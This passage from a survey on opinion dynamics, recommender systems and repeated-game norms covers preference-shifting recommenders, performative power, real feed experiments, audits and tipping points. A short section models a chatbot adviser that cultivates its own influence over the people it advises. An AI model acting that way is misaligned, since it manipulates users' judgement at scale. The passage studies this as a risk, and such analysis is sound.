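Other models restrict the designer differently. In *PDE-constrained optimal control of a leader-follower opinion formation model* (2025), the designer pushes only a group of leaders, who then influence the followers. In *Control strategies and trends to equilibrium for kinetic models of opinion dynamics* (2025), the designer changes only how active people are, which leaves the average opinion unchanged. *Control of kinetic opinion dynamics in popularity-adaptive social networks* (2025) shows that when groups have different targets and everyone gives everyone else equal weight,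 the average opinion moves to a weighted average of the targets. For example, if one platform pushes 70 per cent of people towards 0.8 and a rival pushes the rest equally hard towards 0.2, the average settles at 0.62.

### Weak anchors

In the averaging model, a constant push would move opinions to the end of the scale, because nothing pulls them back. The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds an anchor, a pull towards each person's starting opinion. A simple version is

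dx_i/dt = w(m − x_i) + k(x_i(0) − x_i) + u

where w is the pull of other people and k the rate of return to the starting point. Averaging over the population cancels the term with w and leaves

dm/dt = k(m₀ − m) + u

where m₀ is the average starting opinion. A constant push u therefore settles the average at m₀ + u/k. If the anchor is weak, even a small push has a large effect in the end, though it takes a long time to show. The table gives the shift in average opinion when everybody receives a push of 0.5 degrees per week on a 100-degree scale.

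| Return rate k per week | After 1 week | After 26 weeks | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 11.4 | 50 |

A one-week trial could hardly tell these two populations apart, although the long-run effects differ by a factor of ten.

A recommender can also change opinions without having a target. *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (2024) adds a recommender to an anchored model and has it choose the average of the users' current opinions, which is the position that best matches them. The opinions then stabilise. If all users respond equally, the recommender reduces disagreement without moving the average. With w = 0.4 and k = 0.1, differences of opinion settle at a fifth of their original size without the recommender, and at a tenth if recommendations add a further pull of 0.5 towards the average.

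### How engagement can change preferences

Most platforms choose content for engagement, meaning clicks, viewing time and similar signs of interest. A made-up example shows how this can drive opinions apart. Let x now be a user's political lean, with 0 as neutral, and r the lean of what the platform shows. Engagement is worth g·x·r, so users engage more with content that shares their lean, and strongly slanted content costs the platform r²/2 in lost advertising. The best choice for today is r = g·x. If the content pulls the user at rate b, the lean changes at the rate

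dx/dt = −kx + b·g·x = −(k − bg)x

With k = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a slight lean fades if g is below 0.5 and grows if g is above it. Nobody intended this growth, since the platform only matched content to the user's present taste. Even when g is below 0.5, engagement slows the user's return. At g = 0.4 the effective return rate is 0.02 instead of 0.1, so any outside push moves the user five times as far.

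Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, find a similar threshold in a model with many topics and a network of users. Their recommender is rewarded for engagement and penalised for polarisation and for large departures from the path opinions would take without it. The system is stable when the weights on these terms meet simple conditions, but it can become unstable if the weight on engagement is too large. A follow-up, *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), designs the recommender in two steps, first finding the best long-run combination of opinions and recommendations and then a feedback rule that brings the population to it.

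A recommender that plans ahead has a further incentive to change users, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to detect such changes before a platform deploys a new recommender:

1. Train a model on past recommendations and choices. It infers each user's current preferences from what they chose, given an assumption about how preferences lead to choices.
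2. Use the model to simulate how the same users would choose, and how their preferences would change, under the new recommender.
3. Compare the simulated preferences with a "safe" path, either the users' initial preferences or the ones they would develop if they saw random content.

The comparison asks how much users would have valued the same items if their preferences had followed the safe path. Let x_t be the item a user chooses at time t, u_t the user's preferences under the recommender, and u_t^safe their preferences on the safe path. The distance between the two is then the expected value of

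Σ_t (x_tᵀu_t − x_tᵀu_t^safe)

A large distance means that the items appeal mainly to preferences that the recommender has itself produced.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. The "myopic" recommender in the table maximises immediate engagement, and the others use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a longer period. The penalised one is also rewarded for choosing items that suit the two safe paths.

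| Recommender | Value under current preferences | Under initial preferences | Under preferences from random content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

An ordinary engagement metric measures only the first of these values, so it would favour the unpenalised long-term recommender, even though its users end up with items they would originally have slightly disliked. The penalty prevents most of this but moderately reduces engagement.

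In these runs the researchers knew the simulated users' true preferences. When they estimated preferences from behaviour, the unpenalised long-term recommender's score under initial preferences was 1.28 rather than −0.08. The estimate understated the problem but still ranked the recommenders correctly. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would gain from shifting preferences, so it shows only that the effect is possible. They note that nobody had yet measured how often this happens in practice.

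Chatbots that give advice can be part of a similar loop. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an adviser whose influence results from its own advice. If the adviser constantly cultivates its influence, that influence settles at η/(η + δ). This happens, for example, when cultivation raises influence by η times its distance from 1 and fading lowers it by δ times its current level. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, influence settles at 91 per cent, so slow fading has much the same effect as a weak anchor. The model leaves out changes in what the person values, which Carroll and colleagues study. When millions of people consult the same chatbot, any slant in its advice pushes them all in the same direction, whereas the slants of many separate human advisers would partly cancel out.

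### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how much a platform can change its users. Let z(u) be the data that describe user u under the platform's present policy, and z_f(u) what they would be if the platform took action f. Performative power is

the largest value, over all available actions f, of (1/|U|) Σ_u E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

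where U is the set of users and dist measures the difference between two sets of data. It is the average change per user under whichever action changes users most. The data might be viewing time, purchases or answers to a survey, so a platform can have a lot of power over one and little over another.

A platform with little performative power gains almost nothing by trying to steer its users rather than fitting its model to them as they are. Hardt and colleagues compare the latter to price-taking. In their theoretical market, a monopoly can have considerable performative power because users will accept burdens up to the full value of the service to keep it. Two firms with perfectly interchangeable services have no performative power in equilibrium.

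Hardt and colleagues use an earlier study of search advertising to estimate a lower bound on a platform's performative power over clicks. Moving an advertisement from the second position to the first raised its clicks by 0.0048 per impression, or 21 per cent of the click rate in the second position. The platform could make such a swap for everybody, so its performative power is at least 0.0048, assuming that what one user sees doesn't affect what another does. *Performative Prediction* adds that investigators can use the measure to judge what a platform could do or to quantify the effect of something it has already done.

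Clicks are weak evidence of beliefs, but experiments that change people's feeds and then survey them can give a lower bound on performative power over opinions. An average effect of zero does not prove that this power is absent. If a new feed moves half of the users 5 degrees in one direction and the other half 5 degrees in the opposite direction, the average opinion doesn't change, but performative power is at least 5 degrees.

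### Experiments on real feeds

Four recent studies tested how recommendations affect political attitudes. Liu, Hu and colleagues built an imitation of YouTube and gave some participants more partisan recommendations (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, 2025). Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to show users of X fewer or more posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned users of X to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one, and paid them to keep that setting (*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, 2026). Stray, Baker and colleagues tested five new ranking algorithms, most of them designed to reduce hostility between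 parties, on three platforms (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026).

| Change | Participants | Duration | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan videos on an imitation YouTube | Nearly 9,000 in four experiments | 23 minutes on average | No detectable polarisation |
| Fewer hostile posts on X | 727 | 7 days | 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| More hostile posts on X | 529 | 7 days | 2.48 degrees colder towards the other party |
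| X's algorithm switched on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Policy views 0.12 standard deviations more conservative; no effect on polarisation |
| X's algorithm switched off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | No detectable effect |
| Five new rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Polarisation index 0.027 standard deviations lower |

The participant numbers include the control groups. The viewing time in the first row comes from the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Such a short exposure is weak evidence about the effects of years of use.

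The effects are small, and some are uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 2.11-degree change runs from 0.15 to 4.06. Stray and colleagues found significant effects on only three of their ten main outcomes, and none on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Even if the rankings had no effect, ten independent tests at the 5 per cent level would have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive. But all five rankings lowered the polarisation index, two of them significantly, and the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other fell by 1.5 degrees, close to Piccardi and colleagues' result.

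A platform can reduce polarisation without losing much engagement. Piccardi and colleagues detected no significant change in engagement. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, people spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Their experience of the platforms was slightly worse on average.

Gauthier and colleagues' experiment may explain why earlier studies of Facebook and Instagram found no political effects when they replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed. Users who switched X's algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists. At the end of the experiment, even their chronological feeds contained 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts. Switching the algorithm off doesn't remove the accounts a user already follows. In the anchored model, the algorithm apparently moved users' anchors as well as pushing their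 opinions away from them, so opinions need not return when the algorithm is switched off. However, users who started with the algorithm off had chosen that setting and may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

Months of treatment did not change attitudes far more than Piccardi and colleagues' single week did, as they should have if effects added up over time. This suggests that opinions soon stop moving, although the interventions also differed in strength. Why opinions stop affects how far a platform could move them. In the anchored model, the shift from pushing one person settles at u/(w + k) because untreated friends hold that person back. If the platform pushes everybody, the friends move too, and the shift is u/k. With u = 0.5, w = 0.4 and k = 0.1, an experiment on a few users would find a shift of 1 degree, while pushing everybody would produce 5. With k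 = 0.01, the experiment would find 1.2 degrees, while pushing everybody would eventually produce 50.

No real population is likely to be this simple, but Stray and colleagues acknowledge the underlying problem that their experiment could not measure the effects of changing everyone's feed. They expect these effects to strengthen their result, because less polarised users share less polarising content and because journalists and politicians would adapt to what the algorithm favours. They also couldn't change feeds on phones, where most use happens. The experiments therefore rule out large, rapid effects of these changes on individual users, but they don't establish how far a platform could move a whole population over several years.

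### Which changes are illegitimate

A recommender that changes people's preferences doesn't necessarily harm them, since it can help them acquire new tastes and correct their mistakes. Asking users afterwards whether they are satisfied isn't enough to tell whether a change was harmful, because a system that completely replaced their preferences could still leave them content.

Carroll and colleagues treat any large departure from a safe path as a reason to investigate. If the safe path were the user's initial preferences, most learning would count as a departure. They instead use the way preferences would develop if the user could see all the available content and choose freely. Nobody can observe that, so they substitute random recommendations. But random recommendations reflect whatever creators produce, which may be slanted. The chronological feed is not a neutral baseline either, because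 the algorithm has already influenced whom people follow.

The rankings that Stray and colleagues tested are designed to change users' attitudes, so a strict comparison with initial preferences would count against them. A baseline therefore can't replace a judgement about aims. The researchers say they want to make political conflict constructive, without eliminating it or enforcing consensus. Somebody who accepts this aim may still object to a platform pursuing it without users' knowledge, whereas the participants in the experiment had at least agreed to take part. Hardt and colleagues likewise separate power from harm. A high value on their measure of power means that a platform could change its users a great deal, but showing that this would be wrong requires a further argument.

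### How users push back

*Interactive Recommendation Agent with Active User Commands* (2025) describes a recommender that users can instruct in ordinary language to change their feeds. In live use, the variety of categories users saw rose by 0.88 per cent, and the variety they clicked on rose by 1.44 per cent. These requests give users more control, but they express users' current preferences, including any that earlier recommendations produced.

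The experiment on X suggests that turning off the algorithm may come too late to undo its effects. Leaving the platform also removes the accounts a user follows, and Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised. In Hardt and colleagues' model, the option of leaving also protects those who stay, because it limits how much the platform can impose on them. That protection requires an acceptable alternative, which many users of a large social network lack while their friends remain there. Users who stay can also coordinate to change what the platform's model learns, as the résumé experiment showed.

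## Norms, monitoring and targeted punishment

An agent too small to move the mean field can still have influence if a norm makes others respond to what it does. David Hume doubted this could work on a large scale. He argued that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow, because each knows the project will collapse if he fails to do his part, but a thousand people can't, because each will try to leave the work to the others. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) quotes this passage at the outset.

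The neighbours succeed because they care about the future. Let δ now be the discount factor, so a payoff in the next round is worth δ times the same payoff today. An agent then looks roughly 1/(1 − δ) rounds ahead. Suppose two agents in the effort game make full effort as long as both have always done so, and otherwise return permanently to an effort of 0.25, where naive learners settle. An agent that slacks earns at most 0.175 instead of 0.1 in one round, but about 0.044 instead of 0.1 in every later round. An agent gains nothing by slacking if δ is at least 0.57.

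The folk theorem generalises this example. If agents are patient enough and know enough about each other's conduct, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium, provided each agent gets more than the others could hold it down to. The theorem holds for any fixed number of agents, so a large population does not by itself prevent cooperation. If a million agents can all see each other's effort, and all stop working permanently once anyone slacks, full effort is an equilibrium whenever δ is at least about 0.64.

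### How noise hides one agent

Sugaya and Wolitzky give an example in which agents learn only whether anybody defected in the last round. If nobody makes mistakes, this information can sustain cooperation among any number of agents, because a single defection changes what everyone learns. But suppose each agent does the opposite of what it intended 1 per cent of the time. When all agents intend to cooperate, a group of ten has no defections in about 90 per cent of rounds, while a group of a thousand has none in only about one round in 23,000. In the larger group, a deliberate defection therefore almost never changes what the others learn.

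Green (1980) and Sabourian (1990) proved early versions of the general result. If agents observe only a noisy aggregate on which each has little effect, then for a fixed discount factor δ the equilibria of the repeated game approach those of the one-shot game as the population grows. Economists call such results anti-folk theorems. Green considered only trigger strategies, in which a bad signal sets off a punishment, and both papers give results only for the limit as the population grows.

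Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, replaced the limit with a bound for populations of any size. They measure how well a signal hides an individual with differential privacy, a standard that computer scientists devised for protecting people's data. Let P(E) be the probability of some event E in what the agents observe, and P′(E) its probability after one agent changes its action. The signal is (ε, γ)-differentially private if, for every such change and every event,

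e^(−ε) · P′(E) − γ ≤ P(E) ≤ e^ε · P′(E) + γ

When ε and γ are small, nobody can tell from the signal what any one agent did. With payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, agents who share such a public signal must play an approximate equilibrium of the one-shot game in every round. None of them can be giving up more than

η = (δ/(1 − δ)) · (ε + γ)

by not choosing its best action for that round. The proof considers an agent that deviates once. The deviation changes the probabilities of future events so little that the agent's expected future payoff, averaged per round, falls by at most ε + γ. Any larger immediate gain, after weighting by 1 − δ for the present and δ for the future, would make the deviation worthwhile.

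In the mean-field prisoner's dilemma, payoffs run from −1 to 4 and defecting always yields 1 more than cooperating, so the temptation is 0.2 on the rescaled range. Suppose a million agents see the share of cooperators with a normally distributed error of one percentage point. One agent's choice changes the share by a ten-thousandth of that error, which changes the probability of any event by at most 0.00004. With δ = 0.999, η is 0.04, so no agent can cooperate more than 20 per cent of the time. With ten million agents, the limit is 2 per cent.

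This bound rules nothing out when agents are patient enough. With a million agents and δ = 0.9999, for example, η is 0.4, which is larger than the temptation. Where the bound does apply, it also excludes repeated-game equilibria that are worse than the one-shot ones, such as those in which agents punish each other for behaving well.

Pai and colleagues extend the result to private signals, with approximate correlated equilibria in place of Nash equilibria. In one of their examples, each agent receives noisy estimates of what each of its actions would have earned, the kind of feedback many no-regret learners use. Repeated play adds almost nothing here if each agent's effect on any other's payoff is well below 1/√N. Payoffs that depend on a population average easily meet this condition, because each agent's effect is of order 1/N.

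Norms remain possible when signals reveal more. Publishing the actions of k randomly chosen agents gives ε = 0 and γ = k/N. For a million agents with δ = 0.999, a sample of ten gives an η of about 0.01, but a sample of a thousand gives an η of about 1, which rules nothing out.

### How much information a norm needs

Sugaya and Wolitzky measure the information available to a whole population. In their model, each agent's action leads to an individual outcome, with random error that is independent across agents. The public signal depends only on these outcomes. Its channel capacity, C, is the most it can reduce uncertainty about the outcomes in one round. C can't exceed the logarithm of the number of possible signals, so a yes-or-no signal carries at most one bit.

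Their first theorem bounds the average temptation, which is the most an agent could gain by deviating from how the population plays over the whole repeated game, averaged over all agents. In any Nash equilibrium it is at most

κ · R · √( (δ/(1 − δ)) · (C/N) )

where R is the range of payoffs and κ a constant that is larger when errors are rarer. If (1 − δ)N/C is large, agents must therefore behave almost as they would in a single round.

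Over the 1/(1 − δ) rounds that an agent looks ahead, the population receives C/(1 − δ) bits, or C/((1 − δ)N) bits per agent. Cooperation fails when this is far below one bit per agent. For a million agents with δ = 0.999, (1 − δ)N is 1,000, so cooperation requires C to be at least on the order of 1,000 bits per round. The noisy share of cooperators in the earlier example carries fewer than five bits, however many agents there are.

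A thousand bits is a rough scale for this population, not a proven threshold. If outcomes are wrong 10 per cent of the time and the temptation is a fifth of the payoff range, the formula rules out full cooperation among a million agents only when C is less than about half a bit. The formula's scaling with N is more informative than its constant.

The proof has three steps:

1. If an agent's deviation noticeably changes the distribution of signals, the signal must contain information about that agent's outcome.
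2. Because the errors are independent, the information about separate agents adds up to at most C, so the average agent accounts for at most C/N. This resembles the limit on pivotal players in one-shot games.
3. An agent's incentive to behave well is limited by its influence on the signal and by its patience, according to a result from Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*.

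The last step improves on earlier work, which bounded incentives one round at a time. A review of a patient agent's conduct has to cover roughly 1/(1 − δ) rounds to matter to that agent. Over that many rounds, random errors make the total fluctuate by about 1/√(1 − δ), so a single action is unlikely to decide the review. Earlier methods could rule out cooperation only when (1 − δ)²N/C was large, and for a million agents with δ = 0.999, (1 − δ)²N is only 1.

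The theorem holds regardless of who receives the information, even if a mediator alone sees the signal and privately tells each agent what to do. Discipline depends on whether information grows with the population. A market price, the stock of fish in a lake or a team's total output is one number for everybody, so its capacity stays roughly constant as the population grows. On platforms such as eBay and Airbnb, each participant has a separate rating, so capacity grows in proportion to N and a larger population is no harder to discipline. The same is true when agents meet in pairs and each observes its partner.

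Some norms need little information because they restrain few agents. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe a seller who is tempted to deliver low quality to many buyers, while the buyers have no reason to cheat. One bit per round about the seller's quality is enough, however many buyers there are.

The result requires agents' errors to be independent. If agents interact in groups of K whose errors are related, KC replaces C in the bound. If the whole population's errors are related, K equals N and the bound no longer depends on the number of agents.

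### Audits and collective punishment

A population with limited information can monitor a few agents closely instead of monitoring all of them poorly. Suppose any agent caught slacking in an audit is excluded from the shared project in the effort game and earns nothing from then on. An agent gains 0.18 by slacking for one round, but if excluded it loses 0.1 per round, or about 100 in total when δ = 0.999. An audit probability of at least 0.0018 per round is therefore enough to deter it. For a million agents, this takes about 1,800 random audits per round. Even if one audit in a hundred wrongly reports slacking, an honest agent has only about a 2 per cent chance of exclusion over 1,000 rounds.

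Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that random audits can sustain almost any outcome that improves on the one-shot equilibria. The result holds if the public learns each agent's outcome with the same independent probability each round and (1 − δ)N·log N/C is small. For a million agents with δ = 0.999, the number of audits per round must be large compared with about 13,800. This requirement is within a factor of log N of the amount below which cooperation fails, so no other way of using the same amount of information could do much better.

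The factor of log N comes from the proof of the theorem. The scheme used there divides time into blocks and keeps an account of rewards for each agent, based only on signals about that agent. If any account grows unusually large, the scheme breaks down for everybody until the end of the block. It takes more information to make it unlikely that any of N accounts will grow that large than to make it unlikely for one. Keeping the accounts separate also ensures that no agent can gain by upsetting another's account.

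Hume's neighbours rely on a different threat, the collapse of the whole project. Sugaya and Wolitzky model such collective punishment by requiring that all agents' future payoffs rise and fall together, as they do in a price war. The best collective scheme is then a test that everybody fails if the number of good outcomes drops below some threshold. Let g be the gain from defecting and L the loss to each agent when the population fails the test. The scheme has to satisfy

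(probability that one agent decides the test) · L ≥ g

(probability of failing the test) · L ≤ R

The first condition deters defection. The second holds because expected punishments can't lower an agent's payoff by more than the range of payoffs. Together they require the chance of being decisive to be at least g/R times the chance of failure. But in a large population, random errors cause nearly all failures, which would have happened whatever one agent did. The only way to raise the ratio is to set the threshold so low that failure becomes extremely rare, and then L has to be enormous. L can't exceed about R/(1 − δ), so agents need patience that grows exponentially with N.

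If outcomes are wrong 10 per cent of the time and the temptation is a fifth of the payoff range, a thousand agents would have to look at least 45 rounds ahead, and ten thousand agents about two trillion. For a million agents, the number has more than a thousand digits. Better monitoring doesn't help, because everybody already sees every outcome in this calculation.

Large cartels and communities seem to have learned to monitor members individually and punish those who break the rules. Sugaya and Wolitzky mention the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, which organises more than 7,000 producers and accounts for over 90 per cent of Canadian output. It monitors individual sales, and producers who break its rules risk searches, fines and eventually the loss of their farms. Producers don't appear to comply out of fear of a general price war.

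### Agents that never cooperate

So far we have assumed that every agent will cooperate if it pays. Real populations probably include some agents that never will, and *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that this can destroy cooperation even when everybody is extremely patient and sees everything. The contagion strategies that Kandori and Ellison proposed for anonymous partners are obviously fragile, because an agent that meets a defector starts defecting against everyone. A single persistent defector therefore eventually ends cooperation in the whole population.

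The theorem covers every other strategy too. Suppose each agent has a small independent chance of being a bad apple, which always defects. If a rational agent imitates one, the others see n + 1 defectors instead of n. They can hardly detect the difference because nobody knows how many bad apples there are. Let Δ be the distance between the probability distribution of the number of bad apples and that distribution shifted by one. When the expected number λ is large but a small share of the population, Δ is about 1/√(2πλ). Δ is about 0.04 when λ is 100, and about 0.37 even when λ is only 1.

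The original theorem assumes that payoffs depend only on how many agents take each action. This leaves no way to hurt one defector without hurting everybody else, even if the others know exactly who it is. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, allow agents to treat each other differently and ask which sanctions then work. The crucial question is whether a defector always does better than the population average. If it does, a rational agent gains by posing as a bad apple, and almost everyone defects in equilibrium. Their result gives the bound

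share of rational agents' actions that are cooperative ≤ ((1 + c)/c) · Δ

where payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and c measures the defector's advantage. If a share p of the population cooperates, a defector beats the average by at least c·p. In the mean-field prisoner's dilemma, c is 0.2. If 1 per cent of a million agents are bad apples on average, Δ is 0.004, and rational agents can cooperate at most 2.4 per cent of the time, however patient they are.

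Fines can sustain cooperation where rewards fail. Suppose agents can send money to those who contribute to a public good, but lose one cent of every dollar in the transfer. Cooperation collapses because an agent that neither contributes nor sends money still does better than average. The transfers only move money among the other agents and waste a little of it. If the population can impose fines that free-riders can't refuse, it can push them below the average, and rational agents then prefer to contribute.

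Refusing to help defectors can work as a fine. When agents meet in pairs and know their partners, rational agents can help each other and refuse to help anyone who has defected. They show they are rational by cooperating in the first round. This stops working if helping also benefits bystanders too much. Suppose helping costs 1 and gives the partner 3. The pair gain 1 each on average, so if each bystander gains more than 1, a free-rider does better than average just by being a bystander.

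Bad apples also limit targeted punishment in a game like the effort game without exclusion. The population can reward some agents by letting them work less while others work more, but the punished agents must then do the extra work themselves, and a bad apple will refuse to do it.

An outside payer can avoid the problem. In a 2022 working-paper version of the same study, Sugaya and Wolitzky add a principal who has ample funds and is known to be rational. The principal can sustain effort by paying each agent that works, although the agents couldn't sustain it by paying each other.

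### Identity, records and sanctions

To influence its members in these ways, a large population needs identities that last from one round to the next, records of what each agent did and sanctions that apply only to that agent. These requirements depend on each other. In the audit example, an excluded agent that can return under a new name loses only the price of the name. With 1,800 audits per round, that price would have to be about 100 for exclusion to deter agents, which is what an honest agent earns in 1,000 rounds. With ten times as many audits, a price of 10 would be enough. Honest newcomers would also have to pay it, unless the population had another way to recognise returning agents.

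If operators can start new AI agents at almost no cost, a reputation attached to a single account is likely to be a weak deterrent, so records have to follow the operator. When an operator runs many copies of one policy, records are more useful in one respect, because auditing one copy provides information about the others. But a sanction on one copy won't deter an operator who can replace it, so the sanction has to reach whoever chooses the policy and collects the payoffs.

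A norm also requires agents that look ahead. The folk theorem shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium, but not that learners will reach it. A naive learner in the audited project follows the slope of its immediate payoff, which doesn't include the threat of exclusion, so it drifts from full effort towards 0.4. It can then slack for an average of about 555 rounds before an audit catches it. A standard no-regret learner has a similar problem, because regret doesn't account for how others would have responded. Publishing audit results would speed up learning, since each agent could see about 1,800 cases per round instead of waiting for its own. But an agent has a reason to change its behaviour only if it expects the others to treat it as they treated the agents in those cases.

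## When a small minority can still move a large population

In a single learning step, one agent's effect on the population average shrinks as 1/N. But the other agents respond to that effect, then to one another's responses, so over many steps a small effect can grow into a large one. How well the infinite-population limit approximates a large finite population therefore depends on how strongly agents respond to each other and how long the process runs.

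### Amplification and the order of limits

Set payoffs aside in the effort game and look only at how effort spreads. Suppose a share β of the agents is committed, meaning that they keep their effort at 1 whatever the others do. Unlike a bloc that optimises its own payoff, they never adjust. The others are naive learners, who settle at a/c times the average. Call a/c the coupling. Average effort then settles at

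m = β/(1 − (1 − β)a/c)

Suppose c = 1, η = 0.1 and β = 0.001, and everybody else starts at zero. The committed agents eventually raise average effort to 0.0017 at a coupling of 0.4, and to 0.091 at a coupling of 0.99. Average effort gets about two thirds of the way to its final level in about 17 updates at the weaker coupling, but takes about 900 at the stronger one.

A single committed agent has β = 1/N, and the formula becomes 1/(N(1 − a/c) + a/c). For any fixed coupling below 1, the agent's influence falls as 1/N. At a coupling of 0.99, one agent in a population of a million raises the average by only 0.0001. To raise it to 0.5, the coupling would have to be within about a millionth of 1. A minority that remains a constant share of the population can have the same effect with much weaker coupling. At 0.99, 1 per cent of the agents can raise the average to 0.5.

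At the critical coupling, a/c = 1, naive agents move towards the average. Any common level of effort is an equilibrium, so the population does not drift back to zero. A single committed agent eventually brings everyone to its own level of effort, and each update closes a fraction η/N of the remaining gap. The table shows the other agents' effort.

| Updates | 1,000 agents | 1,000,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
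| 1,000 | 0.095 | 0.0001 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.010 |
| 10,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

The committed agent's effect goes to zero as the population grows if the number of updates is fixed, but it becomes complete as the updates continue if the population is fixed. A theorem's conclusion can therefore depend on the order of the two limits.

The usual theorems apply over a time span fixed in advance. *Differential Equation Approximations for Population Games using Elementary Probability* (2023) gives a version in which, for a fixed time span T and tolerance ε, the probability that the finite population strays from the mean-field path by more than ε before T goes to zero as N grows. Other results cover long-run behaviour.

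A fixed time span is usually enough for analysing an agent's incentives, because an agent that discounts the future cares little about what happens after ten million updates. *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-Time Finite State Space Games* (2026) proves that a mean-field equilibrium is nearly an equilibrium of a large finite game when players discount their payoffs. This guarantee can therefore hold even if a stubborn agent, which isn't maximising its payoff, would eventually move the whole population.

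The critical case, a coupling of exactly 1, is also fragile. A slight extra penalty on effort brings the coupling below 1 and restores the 1/N rule. Nothing corrects random errors in the critical case, so a finite population would drift even without a committed agent.

### Tipping points

A minority can also move a population that has several equilibria, by pushing it from one to another. Suppose everybody uses one of two equally good words. In each round, every uncommitted agent observes three random choices from the previous round and adopts the majority's word. If a share p of the population uses the new word, the probability that an agent adopts it is

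f(p) = 3p² − 2p³

With a committed share C, the population comes to rest where p = C + (1 − C)f(p). If the population starts with the old word, adoption of the new one stalls at a low level when C is below 1/9, or 11.1 per cent. Above that share, the low resting point disappears and the whole population adopts the new word. With 10 per cent committed, only about 7 per cent of the others use the new word at any time, but with 12 per cent committed, all of them end up using it.

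This threshold is a share of the population, so it doesn't shrink to zero as the population grows. The mean-field equation predicts it correctly if the model treats the committed agents as a separate group. Tipping a billion agents still takes 111 million committed ones.

A finite population can tip by chance even when its committed minority is below the threshold. The stalled population with 10 per cent committed would tip if the new word's share rose from 1/6 to above 1/3. With 20 agents, two of them committed, random observation has a 0.8 per cent chance of producing such a jump in a single round. With 1,000 agents, the jump would require a fluctuation of 21 standard deviations. Small simulations can therefore make a convention look easier to overturn than it would be in a large population. *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024) reports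 this bias in a related model. With 10,000 agents and 1,000 time steps, simulations of that model matched the theoretical threshold to within about 0.001.

In the same simulations, the threshold rises with the length of agents' memories. In the example above, observing five choices instead of three raises it from 11.1 to 16.5 per cent.

### Agents who reach many others

So far every agent has counted equally in the average. *Mean-field Approximation for Stochastic Population Processes in Networks under Imperfect Information* (2021) notes that the standard approximation applies when everyone can observe everyone else. In an uneven network, a hub can have influence that doesn't shrink as N grows.

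Suppose each ordinary agent in the effort game responds to a mixture of one famous agent, with weight h, and the average of the others, with weight 1 − h. If the famous agent commits to full effort, the others settle at

y = (a/c)h/(1 − (a/c)(1 − h))

With a coupling of 0.4 and h = 0.1, this is 0.0625 whether there are a thousand agents or a billion. The hub affects the others exactly as a committed tenth of the population would.

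An ordinary mean-field model loses this structure because it records how many agents behave in each way, but not who responds to whom. A graphon game keeps it in the infinite limit. Each agent has a position u between 0 and 1, and a function W(u, v), the graphon, gives the weight that an agent at u places on an agent at v. The agent then responds to its own local average,

z(u) = ∫ W(u, v)x(v) dv

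instead of one average for all. For example, let 1 per cent of agents receive half of everybody's attention. W is then 50 when v belongs to this group and about 0.505 otherwise. If the whole group commits to full effort, the others settle at 0.25 at a coupling of 0.4. A model that ignored the network would predict 0.0066.

A graphon can represent a prominent class of agents, but it can't capture the influence of a single hub, because one point on the interval has no weight. A model with such a hub has to include it separately, as a major player.

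### When each agent is almost negligible

The best defence of the infinite limit concerns agents that plan ahead. In *Meanfield approximation of forward-looking population dynamics*, Iijima and Oyama (2025) study a population of N identical agents who leave at random times. A newcomer replaces each one and makes one irreversible choice to maximise its expected discounted lifetime payoff. Payoffs vary smoothly with the distribution of choices. The crucial assumption is that newcomers see only a noisy signal of that distribution, and that a small change in the distribution only slightly changes the signal probabilities.

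Under these assumptions, each agent is almost negligible in every equilibrium once N is large enough. Its choice is within ε of what would be best if it had no effect on anybody. Forward-looking agents may have many equilibria, and the population size needed for the approximation might differ between them, so the proof has to cover all of them at once.

The result fails without the noise. In one of Iijima and Oyama's examples, newcomers contribute to a public good only if they see everybody else contributing. The threat that they will withhold their contributions sustains cooperation even in very large populations if the burden of contributing is small enough. Noise removes this equilibrium once the population is large.

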